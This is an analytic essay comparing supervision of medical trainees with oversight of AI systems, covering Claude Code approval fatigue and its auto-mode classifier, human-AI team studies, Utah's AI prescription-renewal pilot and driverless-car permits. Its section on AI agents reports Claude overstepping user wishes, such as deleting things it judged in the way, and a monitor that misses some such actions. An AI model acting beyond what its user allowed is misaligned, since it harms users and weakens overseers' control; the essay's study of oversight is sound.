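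In Britain, surgical residents sometimes operate without a consultant (a senior surgeon) in the theatre. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,056 operations that residents did without a consultant present to 8,309 in which a consultant was present. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death within four months was almost the same in both groups. The patients of unsupervised residents were 39% less likely to need another operation and 58% less likely to suffer sudden kidney damage.

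The unsupervised residents' patients probably had better kidney outcomes because they were healthier to begin with, since a consultant's absence is unlikely to protect the kidneys. Doctors had classed 29% of them as healthy or only mildly ill, compared with 21% of the supervised residents' patients. Goh and colleagues adjusted for measures like these, but the remaining gap in kidney outcomes suggests that consultants also noticed things the records didn't capture. If so, residents working alone could have caused some harm that the similar death rates don't show.

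Supervised and unsupervised work are also harder to compare when a supervisor can step in halfway. *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes of “Truly Autonomous” Senior Resident-Led with Consultant-Led* examines heart surgery at one institution between 2015 and 2024. It counts 803 operations that residents completed without a consultant scrubbing in, but leaves out another 114 in which a consultant scrubbed in partway through to deal with complications or help the operation along. Residents therefore got help in about one in eight of the 917 operations they started without a scrubbed consultant. Leaving those cases out makes independent residents look better than they were, because some of the operations that went wrong no longer count as theirs.

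### How people check AI agents

A consultant watches one operation at a time, but someone using a programming agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of commands a day, often while thinking about something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives the figure as 97%.

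A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all commands. To measure what share of dangerous commands reviewers catch, somebody has to know which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. 13.6% of them rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

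If the refund company's reviewer caught only 13.6% of mistakes, a $5 check on the agent with the 4% error rate would prevent $2.72 in losses, even if the reviewer never overruled a correct action. After 50 requests, the same check would prevent $1. A rule that sends more actions to the same person can therefore make each check less useful. Treating *d* as fixed leaves this effect out of the formula.

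Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that people needn't approve everything. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they didn't bear the loss of a deleted file, so engineers protecting their own work might do better. But it's hard to believe they would catch close to 80% by the end of a long day.

People also switch off the checks. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approvals, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A company may think that people supervise every action when its staff have turned off much of the supervision.

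Experienced users skip approvals more often than new users but also interrupt more often. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, which may be a better way to supervise. Its figures on why people interrupt only partly support Anthropic's explanation. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Nobody knows what share of the agent's mistakes these interruptions caught, and an interruption comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as sending an email.

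People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. Some of the users who rejected plans probably just changed their minds about what they wanted. Still, reading one plan carefully may be a better use of a person's time than glancing at a hundred commands.

Knowing the subject also helps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how well each user understood the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. In sessions where something went wrong, novices still succeeded 4% of the time and experts 15%. These comparisons adjust for the type and value of the work. But Claude rated both the user's expertise and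 the outcome from the same transcript, and counted correcting Claude as a sign of expertise, so the link may be partly circular.

### Replacing the human reviewer

Anthropic's alternative, called *auto mode*, has a separate AI classifier check the agent's commands and block dangerous ones. In the experiment with paid testers, it stopped 89% of the planted commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions went on. An agent in auto mode is still supervised in the sense used here if the classifier counts as another party, though the same company built both the agent and the classifier.

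The classifier does worse on harder cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, such as deleting something it thought was in the way. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backwards for anyone who actually reads every request, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

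That test also measured *f*. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, it would stop about 0.8 dangerous actions and four harmless ones in every 1,000, so most of its alarms would be false. This matters little, because a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the job. A supervisor that often raises false alarms can be very useful if they cost little to correct. If a false alarm costs $1 and a dangerous action $500, each check prevents about 41 cents in losses and adds less than half a cent in false-alarm costs.

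### People and AI together

The newest evidence, from Anthropic's experiment with the testers, suggests that a person catches little of what an AI check misses. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89% to 89.6%. At those rates, adding a $5 human check to the automated one would save the refund company about 11 cents in losses per action, even with the agent that is wrong 4% of the time.

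Doctors have added little to AI advice in some experiments, and sometimes made it worse. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors how they would manage five written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who couldn't, but about the same as GPT-4 alone.

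In the team's earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors who used GPT-4 evidently missed much of the benefit it could have given them. They may have rejected good answers, or asked worse questions than the researchers' carefully prepared ones.

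*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. For example, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, an AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

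Harmful overruling would produce this pattern. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't reliably tell which of the AI's answers to reject, so they replace too many right answers with wrong ones. In the bird task, people beat the AI by eight points and knew enough to correct its wrong answers more often than they overruled its right ones.

All but the newest of these experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's. Better systems make fewer mistakes, so a reviewer of the same skill has less to correct and is more likely to do harm. On the other hand, most of the experiments asked people for the best answer to a single question. A supervisor who only has to veto obvious disasters has an easier job, and may do it well without being able to do the agent's work.

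### Measuring both kinds of error

An organisation could test whether its supervision helps by randomly assigning an agent's proposed actions to four groups: no check, a human check, an automated check, or both checks. It would do this only where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. Independent experts who didn't know which group an action belonged to would then judge the final result. To measure *d* and *f* directly, the organisation would also add proposals it knew to be wrong or right, at about their normal rates, and block any harmful ones from taking effect. It should vary how many requests each reviewer sees and how well reviewers know the subject, since both seem to matter.

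A trial in surgery would need roughly 80,000 operations to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction in deaths that Kashner and colleagues estimate. Researchers should not randomly assign surgeons to stand back from patients who the surgeons think need them. But surgeons could enter an operation in the trial whenever they were unsure whether to scrub in, and those are the cases in which the trial's result would change what they do.

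People who hold either main view could keep treating a check as a safeguard if checked actions turned out better than unchecked ones even when the agent was more accurate than its reviewers. If checked actions turned out worse, requiring a check because the stakes are high would be a mistake until someone found a better reviewer or limited what the reviewer could overrule.

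## Whether rules for trainees suit AI systems

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to pay $4 and ask an AI system to renew a prescription. The state plans to reduce supervision of the system in stages if it performs well, much as a hospital does with a junior doctor.

Utah law normally reserves this decision for licensed people. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a rule so that a company can test a product, and it did so for Doctronic, whose chatbot answers medical questions. Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it won't intervene.

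### Prescription renewals in Utah

The patient proves her identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The system looks up her recent prescriptions in a national database, and passes her to a doctor if it finds a newer one with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health, and either approves the renewal or refers her to a doctor. She or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

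The stakes limit how much autonomy an AI system can earn. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, covers about 190 common drugs. However well the system performs, it may not prescribe anything new, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug restricted by law because people may abuse it). Within those limits, it can earn independence in three phases.

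| Phase | What doctors review | When they review it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

The first phase has since changed. The signed agreement counted 250 patients in total, while Fortune (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions overall, but that each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

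The new count is much stricter. Under the old count, nearly all the renewals could have been for blood pressure drugs, and the system would have started renewing antidepressants with almost no record on them. By the rule of three, even 250 error-free renewals are compatible with an error rate as high as about 1.2%.

Phase three would catch few individual mistakes. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and got ten wrong, a 5% sample would have only a 40% chance of including any of the ten. Even then, the doctor would see the mistake only after the patient had the drug. Sampling can show over several months that the system is getting worse, but most patients would be relying on the system alone.

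### The results so far

Doctronic's own doctors produced most of the evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In total, 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one doctor.

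The 97% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the second doctor reviewed only cases that the first had questioned, which could raise the rate but not lower it. In the 28% of cases where the system declined to renew, doctors agreed with it 69% of the time and otherwise thought it too cautious.

The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't show the system is safe to use independently. One reason is that the doctors judged each case on the information the system had gathered. If a patient doesn't know that her kidneys are failing, the system and the doctor may both approve a drug that has become dangerous for her.

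In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office accepts that the database of past prescriptions lacks blood tests, new diagnoses and doctors' notes, but replies that pharmacists and doctors already renew prescriptions without them. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency 30-day supply based on the pharmacy's own records, and online doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. The office also admits that these pharmacists and doctors can at least talk to the patient, and that the missing records matter most for long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, because a requirement would exclude many people who have no regular doctor.

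*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises figures that journalists obtained for January to September. There were 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. That is more than 2% of the reviewed cases if doctors reviewed only completed renewals, or about 0.6% if they reviewed every request. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures for the state.

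Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. This is reassuring about the pilot but is little evidence of how the AI would perform alone, since in phase one a doctor can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The office's early update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, also notes that outside testers found weaknesses a hostile user might exploit, and that there was no strong evidence yet of benefits to patients.

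### The medical board's objection

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the pilot only after it began, urged the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that every renewal is a new clinical decision, because the patient may need a different dose or have started another drug. It added that people who keep renewing without an assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years.

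The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials noted that 11 of the 14 board members had signed the letter and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The doctor's review is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't address the board's objection to what comes later.

The office has since set up a working group with the board. It also removed two drugs from the list, the headache drug butalbital and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. The office recommended removing flecainide because of clinicians' concerns about the drug and cited no mistake by the AI, so the removal changed the limit that the stakes place on the AI's autonomy. People can disagree about where that limit belongs. The office says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet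 the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that Nonalgorithmic says patients need blood tests to use safely.

Fierce Healthcare reported that the system was still in phase one seven months into the partnership. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two groups of drugs could have qualified by the end of September. The agreement's first term ended in October, and extending the agreement required a new decision by the office. In November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

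Utah has meanwhile started pilots in riskier work. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes AI systems for acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The acne system can recommend new prescriptions, but only for creams and similar treatments, and at first two doctors must approve each one. It can be considered for lighter supervision only after doctors have agreed with it at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and only if it has never missed a condition that should have made it stop.

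The signed Doctronic agreement lists doctors' agreement as a metric but sets no pass mark. If the 95% standard applied, Doctronic would fail on its 91% figure but pass on its 97% figure. A pass mark is of limited use unless the rule also specifies how to count disagreements.

### Driverless cars in California

California already uses staged permits for machines. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, another for testing them without one, and a third for public use. The permits also limit where and in what conditions the cars may drive.

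The state can move a company back a stage. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver but let it continue testing with one.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. Its cars could still use city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

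Waymo's overall record is very good. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But that average is weak evidence of how the cars behave in a rare situation, and a mistake near road workers at freeway speed could kill someone. California restricted only the kind of driving in which the problem appeared, as a hospital might stop a surgeon from doing one type of operation.

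A long ban from freeways could still cause more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers there too, because some people who would have taken a Waymo will travel in a human-driven car instead. A short ban while Waymo fixes how its cars respond to closures is easier to justify.

### An apprenticeship for software

Utah officials have considered treating AI systems more explicitly as trainees. The state's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists a "digital residency" as one possible way to license them.

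*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes an apprenticeship in which AI agents earn autonomy one skill at a time. An accounting agent might pay routine invoices alone while a person still checks the tax returns it prepares. A human must approve each promotion, but demotion is automatic.

The difference makes sense when promoting a bad agent costs more than holding back a good one. The refund company would lose $11 per refund by promoting the agent that is wrong 4% of the time, but $3 by holding back the one that is wrong 0.5% of the time. Waiting for a person to approve a promotion is therefore fairly cheap, but waiting for a meeting before demoting a bad agent can be expensive.

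Automatic demotion will sometimes penalise a good agent. Suppose the company audits refunds in batches of 300 and demotes an agent if the auditor finds four or more mistakes. The worse agent would fail about 99% of these audits and the better one only about 3%. But over 33 audits, the better agent would have roughly a two-in-three chance of failing at least once. The company would need a quick way to retest demoted agents and restore their autonomy, or all of its good agents would gradually end up back under full supervision through bad luck.

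### Nobody with a licence to lose

Unlike an AI system, a junior doctor has a career to protect. The threat of losing her licence for carelessness gives her a reason to be careful when nobody is watching, and it means an injured patient has someone who must answer for the mistake.

Utah's solution is to put a licensed doctor's name on every renewal. The office says the doctor is responsible and the usual licensing standards still apply. But in the signed agreement, the state promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct rules against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor doesn't deal with the patient directly. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state also agreed not to enforce those rules against Doctronic. Doctors therefore take on much less risk by being named on these renewals than they normally would.

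Patients can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance. But its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the office proposed deleting the disclaimer and exempting renewals under the pilot from the cap.

One reply is that the company can face punishment instead of the individual. Utah can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic has little revenue to lose in Utah itself, since fewer than 600 renewals at $4 each bring in less than $2,400, but a scandal there could ruin its chances of expanding to other states. That incentive to be careful may be stronger than the one most trainees have, but it is less dependable, because a company running out of money may take the risk.

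Deterrence also matters less if an agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. A measured error rate of 0.5% is just as good if the agent achieved it without fear of losing a licence. But however low the error rate, a patient who is harmed still needs someone who can explain what happened and pay compensation.

### Skills that don't come together

A surgeon who can remove a gallbladder can almost certainly close a wound, and supervisors routinely rely on such connections between skills. AI systems have stranger combinations of strengths and weaknesses than people do. For example, OpenAI found that its agents succeeded at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another.

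Utah groups drugs together and counts success with one as evidence about others in the group. The "Inflammation/Pain" class in the agreement's drug list includes both cetirizine, a hay-fever tablet, and prednisone, a steroid for which the office wants regular doctor visits during long-term use. If the groups follow these classes, the system could qualify to renew prednisone independently after 250 renewals that were mostly for hay fever.

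Reviewing 250 renewals of every drug would mean reviewing 47,500 in total, which would take about 60 years at the pace of the first nine months. It would be better to test the system on thousands of simulated patients, concentrating on the most dangerous drugs, and check the results against real cases. A program can complete that many practice cases in a day or two, which nobody could ask of a trainee.

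### One mistake, many copies

A trainee with a mistaken belief can harm only the patients she sees, but every copy of an AI model may share the same mistaken belief, and together the copies may see every doctor's patients.

Suppose 100 doctors each handle 1,000 renewals a year. Each has a 1% chance of misunderstanding a drug interaction that comes up once in every 200 renewals. An AI system that handles all 100,000 renewals has the same 1% chance.

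| | 100 doctors | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong renewals a year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of no wrong renewals | 37% | 99% |
| Wrong renewals if the misunderstanding exists | 5 for each doctor who has it | 500 |

The expected-loss rule gives the same result for both columns if every wrong renewal does the same harm. A health system that could cope with five poisonings but not with 500 should still supervise the AI more closely.

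On the other hand, a repeated mistake is easier to find. At 500 wrong renewals a year, the AI would make about 42 a month, and a 5% sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one in the first month. The same sample would have only a 23% chance of including any of one doctor's five mistakes over a whole year. Once the company finds the fault, it can correct every copy. After the accident in San Francisco, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. A hospital that discovers a common misunderstanding has to retrain its doctors one by one.

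Review works only if the reviewer recognises the mistake before it causes harm. For dangerous work, it would help to limit how many cases the system may handle as well as which ones. A trainee's working hours limit how many patients she can harm, but somebody has to set a limit for an AI system. Utah's first two phases set a maximum number of patients or prescriptions, but phase three does not.

### Updates after qualification

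An update can change an AI system that has already qualified. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found many of its refusals too cautious.

Such a change could easily make the system worse. Doctors agreed with 69% of the refusals, so an update that turned refusals into approvals at random would be wrong about 69% of the time. To do better, the update would have to identify the unnecessary refusals, and the old version's agreement rate doesn't show whether the new one can. Utah's phases are based on numbers of patients and prescriptions, regardless of version, so the old version's cases could still count after the system changes.

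The simplest remedy is to keep the old version in use until the new one has passed its own tests. The company could run all 2,317 past requests through the new version overnight and have doctors review every case where the decision changed. If only 100 decisions changed, the review would take a few hours. Past cases can't reveal every problem, because the new version might ask different questions and get different answers, so the company should also review more of the new version's real work for a while after each update.

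Sending the system back to phase one after every small change would be excessive and would give the company a reason to delay updates that fix dangerous faults. The system should lose its independence only after changes that could affect its decisions, as in Shajari's prototype.

### What independence would teach a machine

One reason to give trainees independence is that they learn from working alone, but this reason is much weaker for AI systems. Working unchecked doesn't make a program more confident or resourceful, and its developers can learn at least as much from cases in which a doctor has marked the mistakes. Unsupervised work can show how patients behave when no doctor is involved, but so can a trial in which doctors check the results shortly afterwards. A regulator can therefore supervise a machine for longer than a trainee without hindering its development, though patients may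 have to wait longer and pay more.

### What is easier with a machine

Some parts of supervising a trainee, most clearly testing, are easier with software. A company can test an AI system on 3,000 simulated patients, and if it makes no mistakes, its error rate on such cases is probably below about 0.1%. But simulated patients may be too straightforward. Real ones forget the names of their pills, photograph the wrong bottle or leave out embarrassing symptoms. Developers may also adjust a system until it does well on the simulation without making it any better with real patients.

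Software can also keep a complete record. The Doctronic agreement requires the system to log every decision point, so a reviewer can see what it asked and what the patient answered. But the log can't include what the patient never mentioned, and in phase three doctors would read at most a tenth of the cases. The agreement also exempts the system from the usual duty to give patients their medical records, so a patient may not have the record that would show what went wrong.

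Finally, a regulator can reduce an AI system's autonomy immediately, while doing the same to a doctor can involve hearings and appeals, and can be awkward for the colleague who has to raise it. In Utah's newer pilots, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing everything the system does.

When an AI system is demoted, someone still has to do the work. If a system handled 100,000 prescription renewals a year and a doctor needed five minutes to review each one, full review would take about 33 hours of doctors' time every working day. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, which is one reason the state wanted the pilot. The more a state relies on such a system, the harder the system will be to demote, unless the state keeps enough doctors available to take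 over.
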